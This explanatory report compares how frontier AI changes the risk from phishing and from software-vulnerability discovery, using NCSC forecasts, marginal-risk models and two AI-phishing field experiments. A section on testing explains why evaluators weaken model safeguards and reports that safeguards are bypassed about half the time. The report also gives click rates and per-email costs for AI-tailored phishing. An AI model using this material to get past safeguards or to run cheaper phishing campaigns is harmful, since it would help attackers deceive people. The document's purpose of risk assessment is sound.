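# How frontier AI affects social engineering compared with the discovery of software vulnerabilities

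## Deceiving people and exploiting code as two ways into a computer system

An attacker can get into a computer system by manipulating the people who use it or by exploiting the software it runs. Social engineering means manipulating people into actions or disclosures that help an attacker. Exploiting software requires a vulnerability, a flaw in the software or its configuration that an attacker could use. Criminals and intelligence services used both methods long before modern AI existed. Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, can now help with either, since they can write fluent personal messages in many languages and read, write and test code. Governments and AI developers want to know how much these models add to what attackers could do without them, for each method.

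In a simple case of the technical kind, hackers reached the refrigeration systems of several French supermarkets in October 2026 and raised the temperature, thawing food. *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (ABC News, 2026) reports an explanation from Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. He said the equipment was old, no longer received updates, and was connected directly to the internet with default passwords. Horne added that this was not an AI attack.

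In July 2020, attackers broke into Twitter by deceiving its employees. They phoned staff, posed as the company's IT help desk and talked some of them into entering their login details on a fake page. They used those details to reach Twitter's internal tools, took over the accounts of well-known politicians, business figures and companies, and advertised a bitcoin fraud from them. New York State's Department of Financial Services investigated and found that the attackers had used no malicious software and exploited no flaw in Twitter's code.

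Most social engineering takes the form of phishing, a deceptive message usually meant to get a click, a password or a payment. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular recipient. On the technical side, an exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet. Once the software's maker issues a fix (a patch), the flaw is called a known vulnerability, and it stays dangerous on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch. The difference matters a good deal for AI because finding a zero-day takes original research, whereas an attacker with a known vulnerability mainly has to find unpatched systems.

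Deceiving people and exploiting code both lead to initial access, the step in which an attacker first gets into a system. The attacker may then move to other machines on the same network (lateral movement), copy data out (exfiltration) or install software that locks files until the victim pays (ransomware).

Intrusions often combine the two. A deceptive email may carry an attachment that exploits a flaw in the program that opens it, or an attacker may log in with a password that an employee was tricked into revealing and then use an unpatched flaw to gain wider control. Phishing typically aims to deliver malicious software or steal passwords, according to the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a January 2024 assessment, and criminals rely on it for much of the initial access that ransomware attacks need.

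Stolen passwords deserve a separate category because an attacker who holds a valid username and password can log in without deceiving anyone at that moment or exploiting any code. The theft often began with deception, but the password may also have come from an earlier breach or been bought from another criminal. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 88% of incidents at large UK organisations started in one of four ways: exploitation of internet-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and exploitation of remote services. The figure combines all four, so it doesn't show which is most common. The categories also overlap, since an incident that investigators file under valid accounts may have begun months earlier with a phishing message. The French refrigerators are also a little hard to classify, because a default password is a configuration flaw, and so a vulnerability,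 yet an attacker who uses one is just logging in.

### What each route demands of an attacker

To deceive people in an organisation, an attacker has to learn who works there, whom they answer to and what sort of request would seem normal to them. The attacker then has to write a message that reads as if the supposed sender had written it. Because most recipients ignore most messages, the attacker also has to send a great many, or keep up a conversation with one person for days. This work doesn't require rare talent, but it takes time, so criminals have long chosen between sending crude messages to thousands of people and careful messages to a few.

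Exploiting code requires scarcer skills than deceiving people. To find a new vulnerability, a researcher has to understand in detail how a program works, search possibly millions of lines of code for a mistake, and then work out whether an outsider could exploit it. Testing takes much of the effort, because a flaw that exists in theory may not yield a reliable exploit. Known vulnerabilities are easier to use because someone else has already found them, but an attacker still needs a working exploit and a way to find the machines that remain exposed.

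There are reasons to expect AI to affect the two routes differently, though they do not all favor the same route. Language models became good at fluent prose before they became good at finding flaws in large programs, which suggests an early gain for deception. But deception already worked fairly well without them, so better prose may improve it only a little. An attacker also can't find out whether a spear-phishing message works until its target reads it. Exploits give faster feedback, because an attacker or an AI model can try one repeatedly on a private copy of the software, with no victim to notice the failures. A successful exploit will also generally work on many machines running the same unpatched software, while a message written for one recipient is of little use against the next.

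The two routes also require different defences. When a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw first, the software's maker can release a fix that protects everyone who installs it. No comparable fix can keep a tired, busy employee from being deceived, although AI can help to filter malicious email, as the NCSC pointed out in 2024. A model that finds vulnerabilities is therefore useful to both attackers and defenders, and its net effect depends on who uses it first and how quickly people install the patches.

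### How the NCSC's judgement moved

The NCSC has published a series of forecasts about AI and cyber attacks that show how expert opinion changed. Its analysts use a fixed scale of probability words, in which "realistic possibility" means a chance of roughly 40 to 50%, "highly likely" means 80 to 90% and "almost certain" means 95% or more. Each forecast has a date and a time limit, and the oldest has already expired.

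In January 2024 the NCSC judged that over the next two years AI would "primarily" offer attackers uplift in social engineering. Uplift is the improvement in an attacker's results from using AI, measured against a stated baseline of performance without it. AI models could already hold a convincing exchange with a victim and produce documents without the translation and spelling mistakes that used to reveal phishing. Publicly available models were good enough for spear phishing, so attackers did not have to build their own. The NCSC expected AI to make existing techniques for vulnerability research and exploit development more efficient, but thought this work would still depend on human experts. More advanced uses would require good training data, money, equipment, and skill in both AI and hacking, and states were most likely to have all of these.

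The NCSC then broke the forecast down by type of attacker. The table below gives its ratings, with the attackers in the rows.

| Attacker | Social engineering and passwords | Malware and exploits | Research on the target | Lateral movement | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices: less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Significant uplift (from low base) | Moderate uplift (from low base) | Uplift | None | Uplift |
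| Capable states, companies that sell to states, organised crime | Uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
| Highly capable states | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift | Moderate uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |

The scale runs from minimal to moderate to plain "uplift" to significant, so "uplift" alone ranks above "moderate". The entry for highly capable states under malware and exploits is different because it gives a chance that uplift will occur but not its size. The NCSC chose this rating because it saw a realistic possibility that such states held enough malicious software to train a model to produce new versions that could evade security filters.

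The NCSC expected novices to improve more than anyone else at phishing, but it qualified that rating with the words "from low base". Novices began with very little skill, so even a large improvement could leave them mediocre attackers. Because the rating describes improvement rather than overall ability, it does not mean that a novice with AI would outperform an organised criminal group, even one without AI. The NCSC's concern about novices was that more people would be able to compromise accounts and devices, and it expected this extra access to contribute to the ransomware trade.

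The text and table of the NCSC's assessment seem to disagree about malware and exploits. In the text, the NCSC wrote that any limited uplift would probably stay with attackers who were already capable, but the table lists moderate uplift for novices and only minimal uplift for capable criminal groups. The two may be consistent if AI could help beginners put together simple malware while adding little to the harder work of professionals. But the table combines simple malware and advanced exploits in one column, so its ratings don't show how much AI helps with vulnerability discovery alone.

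The NCSC's forecast assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning systems that transform society. The NCSC advised keeping that assumption under review because a breakthrough could greatly affect zero-day exploits.

The NCSC's emphasis had changed sixteen months later. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, it judged that the most significant development to come would "highly likely" be AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development. It was most confident about known vulnerabilities, which attackers were already exploiting within days of disclosure. It thought AI was almost certain to shorten that interval further and increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest patches. It was more guarded about zero-days, and thought AI was highly likely to improve their discovery only for skilled groups that could adapt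 a model or build their own for the purpose. It also considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before the forecast period ended in 2027, but tests of AI models on simulated networks in 2026 made that judgement out of date.

The NCSC's 2024 and 2025 assessments addressed somewhat different questions, so the shift in emphasis from deception to code does not necessarily show a reversal. The first concerned where attackers in general would gain most over the next two years, and the second concerned which single development would matter most by 2027. In 2025 the NCSC still listed social engineering among the things that attackers were almost certainly already using AI for, and it did not withdraw the high rating for novices. It did not publish a new table by type of attacker, so the ratings cannot be compared one by one. However, the NCSC now treated AI's help with deception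 as part of the present and expected the next large increase to come from code.

In November 2026, the NCSC extended the series to 2028 with *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, and published its annual review the same month. In the review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency judged AI highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors and unlikely to change their goals. ABC News reported that in the review the agency also considered attackers more likely to use AI to enhance and scale up existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. That fits well with the 2025 forecast about known flaws and less well with the view that AI is mainly a source of zero-days.

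*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Horne also emphasised software flaws, warning that those organisations have tolerated for too long can now be discovered and exploited on a far larger scale. As evidence, Horne pointed to the number of repairs. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the developers of Linux, the operating system on which much of the internet runs, had patched more than a thousand in a month. These figures mostly reflect the work of defenders, and according to Martin, experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation.

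Even so, the NCSC's tone had grown much more urgent since the minimal and moderate ratings for exploits in 2024. In early December 2026, Peter Haigh argued in the NCSC post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

These are all judgements by analysts who draw partly on classified intelligence, and outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind each rating. They also concern different quantities. A rating for novices is about how much individual attackers improve, a count of patched flaws is about what models and researchers can find, and a forecast about ransomware is about harm to victims. AI could double the share of people who fall for a phishing message and still cause less additional damage than one exploit for a widely used program. It could also find thousands of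 flaws that developers fix before any criminal learns of them. Which route a more capable model changes more may therefore depend on the measure used.

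## How the risk added by AI is measured

Researchers call the harm that AI adds marginal risk. It is the expected harm with the AI minus the expected harm at the baseline. "Expected" has its statistical sense of an average weighted by probability, so a 1% chance of losing $1 million counts as $10,000. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the expected harm from one type of attack over a year by multiplying four factors:

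Expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The number of attackers grows if AI lets people attempt attacks they previously lacked the skill for, which was the NCSC's concern about novices. Attempts per attacker rise when AI takes over slow work, such as researching a target or adapting an exploit to a different system. A more convincing message or a more reliable exploit raises the chance of success, which is measured over the whole attack. An attacker who gets into every network but fails to move around inside it nine times out of ten will succeed at most one time in ten, however good AI makes the phishing email. Damage per success goes up if AI helps attackers reach richer victims or find the most valuable data once they are in.

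Murray and colleagues name some of these changes. Volume uplift is an increase in the number of attacks, efficacy uplift is an increase in the probability that an attack succeeds, and target uplift is the ability to attack larger, more valuable and better-defended victims.

An invented example shows how the formula works. None of the figures below are estimates of real crime.

| Invented case | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm |
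|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing without AI | 100 | 10 | 2% | $50,000 | $1.0m |
| Phishing with AI | 100 | 30 | 3% | $50,000 | $4.5m |
| Exploits without AI | 10 | 2 | 5% | $200,000 | $0.2m |
| Exploits with AI | 50 | 4 | 5% | $200,000 | $2.0m |

In this example, AI multiplies the harm from exploits by 10 and the harm from phishing by only 4.5. But phishing has the larger marginal risk, at $3.5m against $1.8m, because it started from a much higher level. A reader who saw only the multipliers could easily and wrongly conclude that exploits are now the bigger problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

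The proportions still matter for forecasting. If AI multiplied each total by the same factor again, phishing would cost about $20.3m and exploits $20m, and the cost of exploits would have risen more than the cost of phishing in that second round.

Because the factors multiply, there is no single way to divide the increase between them. In the phishing case, tripling the attempts alone would add $2.0m and the better success rate alone would add $0.5m, but together they add $3.5m. The remaining $1.0m exists only because both changed, so there is no single correct figure for how much of the damage comes from better writing.

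The formula also treats the factors as independent, although they are not. When SaferAI, the research group behind the model, explained its method in the post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a commenter objected that attacks become more frequent once they are very profitable, and that victims who lose too much money improve their defences. The first effect would make the formula's estimate too low, and the second would make it too high. SaferAI agreed, and said that the biggest drawback of such models is probably that they are static.

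### Choosing the baseline

The largest estimates of marginal risk usually come from comparing the risk with AI to the risk without any AI. SaferAI uses this no-AI baseline in its nine cyberattack scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how SaferAI's researchers estimate the numbers from base rates (how often an event happened in the past), case studies of real incidents and expert review. But criminals already use AI, so nobody can observe what cybercrime would look like today without it. SaferAI's baseline data come largely from before 2024, and some changes since then are unrelated to AI.

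Many studies compare AI with web search instead. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tests of how far models help people with biological or cyber threats typically compare a model's answers, explicitly or implicitly, with what is already on the internet. This makes sense because a model that repeats a public web page adds little. However, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines increasingly include AI, so a "web only" group may get some AI help anyway. That would reduce the measured uplift even though the AI would be just as useful to an attacker.

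Researchers can also use a skilled human as the baseline, to test whether a model could replace scarce expertise. A model that writes phishing emails only as well as a professional shows no improvement over this baseline, but it could be very valuable to a criminal who can't afford to hire a professional.

Developers deciding whether to release a model often want to compare it with an older model or with the best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. If a criminal can already get the same help from a free model, another model with the same abilities would seem to add little risk. But this baseline keeps rising. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

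*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if each new model is compared with the riskiest ones already available, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. In the invented phishing case, ten successive models that each raised the loss by 16% would take it from $1.0m to about $4.4m, though no single release would look alarming. Critics call this a "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* singles out open weights as a particular concern, because a company can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

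*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points to a similar rule in European transport, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. The analogy is limited because a new train usually replaces an old one, while a new AI model is added to those already in use.

Fixing the baseline at a past date avoids this drift but has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a 2025 report by an industry body of large AI developers, notes that a fixed standard could handicap a careful company while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline also ignores changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. The Forum's members had not settled on one approach by then. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Microsoft compared its models with the tools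 available at the time, including open-weight models. The same model could therefore be judged to have a large marginal risk at one company and a small one at the other.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, argue that even when a risky model is already free, another model adds no risk only if criminals know about the free one, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They doubt all three conditions, and think the last is unlikely to hold because models with different strengths can do more harm in combination.

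### A framework made for open models

The most influential method for assessing marginal risk came from a debate about whether companies should release model weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much open models add to the risk of misuse beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. They thought researchers were reaching opposite conclusions because each was assessing a different part of the problem.

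The framework has six steps. The analyst first names a specific threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, and then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place against it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to that risk, judges how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

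Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Julian Hazell's 2023 study of what language models can do for spear phishing had not covered existing defences or shown evidence of marginal risk. Defences such as email filters try to catch malicious messages whether a person or a model wrote them, so a model's ability to write a good lure doesn't establish how many more people will fall for one. The study of cyberattacks was incomplete because it did not set out the existing level of risk. An incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, as Kapoor and colleagues noted, but it can't show on its own that open models have made things worse.

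Kapoor and colleagues also analyzed automated vulnerability detection and judged the marginal risk from open models to be low at the time. Attackers had long had fuzzing tools, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, and defenders could use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the detection of vulnerabilities.

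Kapoor and colleagues reached that verdict in February 2024, assuming that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. That assumption now looks doubtful, and the NCSC's warnings in 2025 and 2026 are largely about the possibility of such a change. Because they wrote the assumption down, it is easy to see which part of the analysis needs redoing.

The framework has other limits, some of which its authors acknowledged. It does not weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, and it cannot assess a threat nobody has thought of. It also depends on evidence that may not exist yet, and people can misread "no evidence of marginal risk" as evidence that the risk is small. A comparison made on release day can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that users can weaken a downloaded model's safety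 protections by training it further, and advises developers to repeat their tests whenever a model's training, tools or abilities as an agent materially change. It also says that most evaluations still do not measure models systematically against a baseline.

The six steps work for closed models too. Kapoor and colleagues suggest comparing an open release with a restricted one, as long as the analyst doesn't just assume that the restrictions work.

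### What each kind of evidence can show

No single type of study measures all four factors in the formula. The table below compares the main ones.

| Evidence | What it measures directly | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Whether a model can solve a fixed set of tasks | Whether solving them helps a real attacker |
| Tests of models acting alone | How far an AI agent gets in an attack, and at what cost | Whether it would work against a live, defended target |
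| Randomised trials with people | How much AI changes people's performance | How many people would actually attack |
| Field experiments | How people respond in their normal surroundings | How much money or data a real attacker would take |
| Incident data | Attacks and losses that really happened | How much AI contributed |

Benchmarks are cheap to run, and researchers can repeat the same one on every new model. But they cover only particular tasks under particular conditions, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that these may leave out the tools, users and permissions that matter elsewhere. Scores can also be too high if the test questions have leaked into a model's training data. SaferAI ran into a more basic difficulty when it asked security experts to translate benchmark scores into chances of success. Some replied that the benchmark task wasn't really relevant to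 the step of the attack they had to estimate.

Tests of models acting alone come closer to a real attack. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) separates them from tests of uplift, in which AI helps a person carry out the attack. A model acting alone does everything itself, from scouting the target to reaching the final goal. Researchers usually run such tests in a cyber range, a simulated computer network. The results can show how much an attack costs to attempt, which affects how often criminals might try it. Results from a range without active defenders tend to overstate what the model can do. These tests also measure exploits better than deception, because researchers can copy a computer network but not an employee.

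Randomised trials are the best way to find out whether AI itself makes the difference. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so that the groups should be alike in other respects. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues did this with 157 people attempting hacking challenges. Such trials are slow and expensive, and many are too small to detect a modest effect, so they may find "no significant uplift" even when AI helped. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists comparable studies in biology, which range from a laboratory study with 8 participants to an OpenAI trial with 100.

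For that reason, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers should stop using formal significance tests in uplift studies and instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions would probably teach developers more about how a model helps, but they would be less useful to anyone who needs a number for the formula. Without significance tests, it is also harder to rule out chance.

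Participants can spoil a trial too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that people in the group without AI may use a commercial chatbot after hours or get tips from people in the group with AI. Someone working for a participation fee may also give up sooner than a criminal expecting a large payout.

An experiment that recruits its own participants also can't measure how many people would have turned to crime. In the invented example, AI increased total losses from exploits tenfold only because more people attacked, and did so more often. The chance of success stayed at 5%, so a trial that compared only success rates would have found no effect.

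In a field experiment on phishing, researchers send harmless test messages to people going about their normal work and count how many respond. This measures one part of the chance of success fairly directly, and it avoids the artificial alertness of people in a laboratory study. However, researchers would need about 3,800 recipients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 2% to 3% in the invented example, at the usual 5% significance level. A click also doesn't necessarily lead to a loss, since the victim may notice the fake page or the bank may stop the payment.

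Incident data are the only evidence of what criminals actually did, but they are poor at isolating AI's part in it. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) found that most reports describe the final damage and not the steps that led to it. It also cites studies that found increases of 135% in social engineering and 260% in voice phishing since ChatGPT came into use. Because those figures compare two periods, they also include the effects of anything else that changed between them. Many databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that these may favour events that attract publicity over those that are most likely or most severe.

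A comparison group can make such records more informative. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is good at finding vulnerabilities. These firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access. The share that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change, so the percentage alone could be mistaken for a fall in attacks. Mosk's comparison is stronger than a before-and-after count, but firms in different countries may have diverged for other reasons, and the data exclude undetected exploitation.

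The evidence for the two routes is also uneven. A 2025 review by Guo and colleagues found that AI-driven attacks on people were already happening on a large scale, while most AI-driven attacks on software had appeared only in research. Comparing phishing with exploits could therefore mean comparing crime statistics with laboratory results, which measure different things.

### Why testers reduce refusals

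Developers train their models to refuse requests that look harmful, and often add filters that block them. Many safety tests use a version of the model with these safeguards weakened or switched off. There are good reasons for this, though it can look like an attempt to exaggerate the model's danger.

A model's refusal to help is little evidence of whether it could have helped. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), developers say in their policies that they intend to test models in ways that do not underestimate their full capabilities. Safeguards can also fail. The *International AI Safety Report* update found that sophisticated attackers could get around them about half the time when given ten attempts. Users can remove them from an open-weight model altogether.

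Safeguards can also affect the result of a trial. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants who had AI met refusals, which slowed them down, so the trial measured the models and their safeguards together. The result is useful for estimating what an ordinary user could do with those products at the time, but less useful for estimating what a determined criminal could do or what would happen if someone stole the model.

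*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, by the research group FAR.AI, argues that companies should publish test results both with and without safeguards. The results without safeguards show how much help an attacker could get if the safeguards failed, and the difference between the two sets shows how much protection they provide. If a company publishes only the results with safeguards, outsiders cannot tell whether a model is weak or is capable but refuses to help.

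Refusals are an imprecise way to prevent this kind of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues noted that looking for vulnerabilities is not necessarily malicious, and that a developer would have to distinguish attackers from people with legitimate reasons. Refusing all such requests would also block people trying to fix the flaws.

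## Experiments with AI-written phishing emails

In two experiments published in 2026, researchers sent people phishing emails that AI had tailored to them and counted how many clicked. About one in ten recipients clicked at a German university, and more than half did in a much smaller group of volunteers. The recipients differed too much for a comparison of the two rates to mean much. Each team also sent emails written by people, and comparing the AI-written and human-written emails within each experiment comes closer to measuring what AI adds.

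### 7,741 employees at one university

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026) tested phishing emails on the staff of TU Braunschweig. The researchers searched the web and found public information linked to 4,010 of the 7,741 staff addresses. The other 3,731 people could receive only generic emails, because the researchers had no information to personalize them with. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned the kind of email each person received.

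The researchers used small open-weight models running on their own hardware for the tailored AI emails. Versions of Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 summarised the public information, and a version of Phi-4, which the researchers had trained further on fictitious examples, wrote the messages. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, wrote three drafts of the generic AI email, and a person picked one. A senior security researcher also wrote 100 tailored emails, spending seven minutes on each. The human-written generic email was adapted from a password-reset message in the university's earlier training.

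| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks per delivered email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper's headline click rate for the AI-tailored emails is 10.0%, which is clicks divided by emails sent. The other three rates count only emails that arrived, and on that basis the AI-tailored rate is 10.4%. The combined rate for the two generic emails is 3.9%.

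Staff could not opt out because the experiment was part of the university's compulsory phishing training. The administration, the data protection officers and the elected staff council approved it in advance. Everyone received a notice before the emails began and an explanation after they ended. Anyone who clicked landed on a page about recognising phishing. The researchers read every email before sending it and removed four. They recorded clicks anonymously so that the employer could not punish anyone, which also meant nobody could withdraw their data afterwards. They have not published their code.

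These safeguards probably lowered the click rates. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people clicked more often without a warning, and TU Braunschweig's staff also had regular training. However, the university had arranged for its spam filter to let all the test emails through, which a criminal could not count on.

The generic emails did equally well whether a human or an AI wrote them, since a gap of 0.4 percentage points is well within chance. The comparison is imperfect, because the human email was about a password and the AI email was a survey invitation. But Galiopoulos, Bethany and colleagues (2024) also found that AI-written messages could match human ones, in a test at another university with 9,129 participants by Czybik and colleagues' count. So fluent prose alone, the NCSC's main reason for expecting an early gain in phishing, seems to add little when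 the human-written email is already competent.

Tailoring made a much larger difference, and the human expert was far better at it than the models. With only 99 delivered emails, the expert's true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's 10.4%. However, all 100 emails came from one specialist, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary criminal would achieve in seven minutes. Czybik and colleagues treat the expert's rate as an upper bound for more advanced models, but the experiment doesn't rule out a model doing better than this particular person.

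### Where the ratio of 2.74 comes from

Czybik and colleagues write that personalisation multiplied click rates by 2.74. Dividing 10.0% by 3.9% gives only 2.56, because the larger ratio includes the tailored emails that the expert wrote by hand. All the tailored emails together drew 354 clicks from 3,276 delivered (10.8%), against 144 from 3,653 for all the generic ones. The 2.74 therefore estimates what tailoring adds, whether by AI or by hand. For the AI emails alone, counting only delivered messages, the ratio is 2.64.

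Even 2.64 is probably too high an estimate of the effect of tailoring, because the two groups of recipients differed. Only staff with public information online received tailored emails, while most recipients of generic emails had none. The researchers anticipated this problem and sent generic emails to 600 people with public information. Of the 547 emails that arrived, 32 (5.9%) led to a click, compared with 3.6% among people without public information. Some of the addresses without public information may have belonged to people who rarely read their email.

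In a like-for-like comparison, AI tailoring raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%, a factor of about 1.8. Because the control group is fairly small, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.5. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is well short of the "almost triples" stated in the paper's abstract.

Unexpectedly, tailoring added almost nothing for the people about whom the search had found the most. The researchers split the recipients into three groups by the length of their profiles. In the groups with short and medium profiles, 12.7% and 12.1% clicked on the tailored email, but only 6.3% did in the group with the longest profiles. Among people similar to this last group, 5.5% clicked on a generic email.

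Czybik and colleagues looked for the reason in the emails. When the models had little material, they stuck closely to it and wrote short messages based on a few facts. When they had more, they paraphrased, drifted from the subject and left out concrete details. People with a large public presence may also be warier of emails from strangers, although the results for generic emails show only a slight sign of that.

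### How "54% against 12%" became a figure about AI

The smaller experiment has had far more publicity. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, sent emails to 101 volunteers in four groups. They recruited people around universities by offering a $5 gift card or donation, and said the study was about targeted marketing emails so that nobody would be on guard against phishing. A university review board approved the deception, and everyone learned the truth afterwards.

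Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote the AI emails, using profiles that GPT-4o had compiled from public sources. In the group with human help, two of the authors could correct the profile or edit the email. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published rates and group sizes.

| Group | Clicked | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: adapted spam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
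| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 36–71% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

AI matched the experts in this study, but the groups were so small that the data are compatible with AI being almost 28 percentage points better or worse. Heiding and colleagues chose the study's size to detect a large effect. It did detect one in the comparison with the control group, but it was too small to establish that two methods are equally effective.

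The experts wrote a single message meant to appeal to any student or researcher and sent it to their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate message for each person. A formatting mistake turned a long stretch of text into a link in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the email as intended. That difference could easily be chance, but the experts' 54% click rate comes partly from emails with the mistake.

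The control email was ordinary spam about a research workshop, which the researchers had toned down until email providers stopped blocking it. It mentioned researchers and a university but was not tailored to the recipient. The increase from 12% to 54% therefore combines the effect of tailoring the email with the effect of having an AI write it. The expert group, who wrote tailored emails without AI, also reached 54%, so the experiment gives no reason to credit any of the increase to AI.

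Heiding and colleagues describe their control group accurately, but others who repeat the numbers tend to leave that description out. heise online's *Researchers*, a news report with a headline about AI making phishing more effective, gave a 3.5-fold increase over random, non-targeted phishing. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 56 studies on AI-generated phishing, cites an industry report for click rates of up to 54% in AI-enabled phishing operations and roughly 12% in traditional campaigns. Those numbers almost certainly come from this experiment. If so, the review attributes results from 26 volunteers at a university to criminal operations, and treats a softened spam email as representative of all phishing written without AI.

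The same design recurs in Maroni (2026), a thesis at the Polytechnic University of Milan, which compared tailored AI emails with one generic message and found a substantially higher click rate for the tailored ones. This is useful evidence that tailoring works, but the study included no tailored emails written by a person, so it can't show how much the AI mattered.

### The same emails, measured against different baselines

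Taken together, the two experiments produce almost any answer about uplift, depending on the baseline.

| AI email | Compared with | Experiment | Baseline rate | AI rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored | Adapted spam | Heiding and colleagues | 11.5% | 53.8% | +42.3 |
| Tailored | Generic emails to similar people | Czybik and colleagues | 5.9% | 10.4% | +4.5 |
| Tailored | Experts' group email | Heiding and colleagues | 54.2% | 53.8% | −0.4 |
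| Generic | Generic human email | Czybik and colleagues | 4.1% | 3.7% | −0.4 |
| Tailored | Expert's individual emails | Czybik and colleagues | 24.2% | 10.4% | −13.8 |

Each row applies to a different kind of attacker. A criminal who now sends the same message to thousands of people, and could never write to each of them individually, gains something like the +4.5 points in the second row. A skilled team that already researches its targets would get fewer clicks per email if it handed the work to the small models that Czybik and colleagues used. Such a team might still switch if the models let it write to a hundred times as many people. In terms of the formula for expected harm, AI may lower the chance of success per attempt and still raise the total, because attackers can make so many more attempts.

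### What a tailored email costs

Czybik and colleagues generated 4,010 tailored emails for about $120, or $0.03 each. Most of the $120 was the assumed cost of renting one graphics processor for 50 hours, and the rest paid for web searches. The models took about 45 seconds per email, while the expert took seven minutes.

At the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, seven minutes of work cost about $4. The expert's emails then cost roughly $17 per click and the AI's about $0.30, even though the expert persuaded more than twice as many people. At the worldwide average of $2.25 an hour, which may be closer to what some criminals could earn elsewhere, the expert's emails cost just over $1 per click. That is less than four times the AI's cost, compared with more than fifty times at the American wage. These figures exclude the cost of building the system and sending the emails.

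Heiding and colleagues found a similar saving. When they did the AI's job by hand for four targets, research took about 23 minutes and writing another 10, whereas the AI did both for about four cents. They went on to estimate an attacker's profit, starting from this formula:

Expected revenue per email = chance of a click × chance that a click leads to money × money per success

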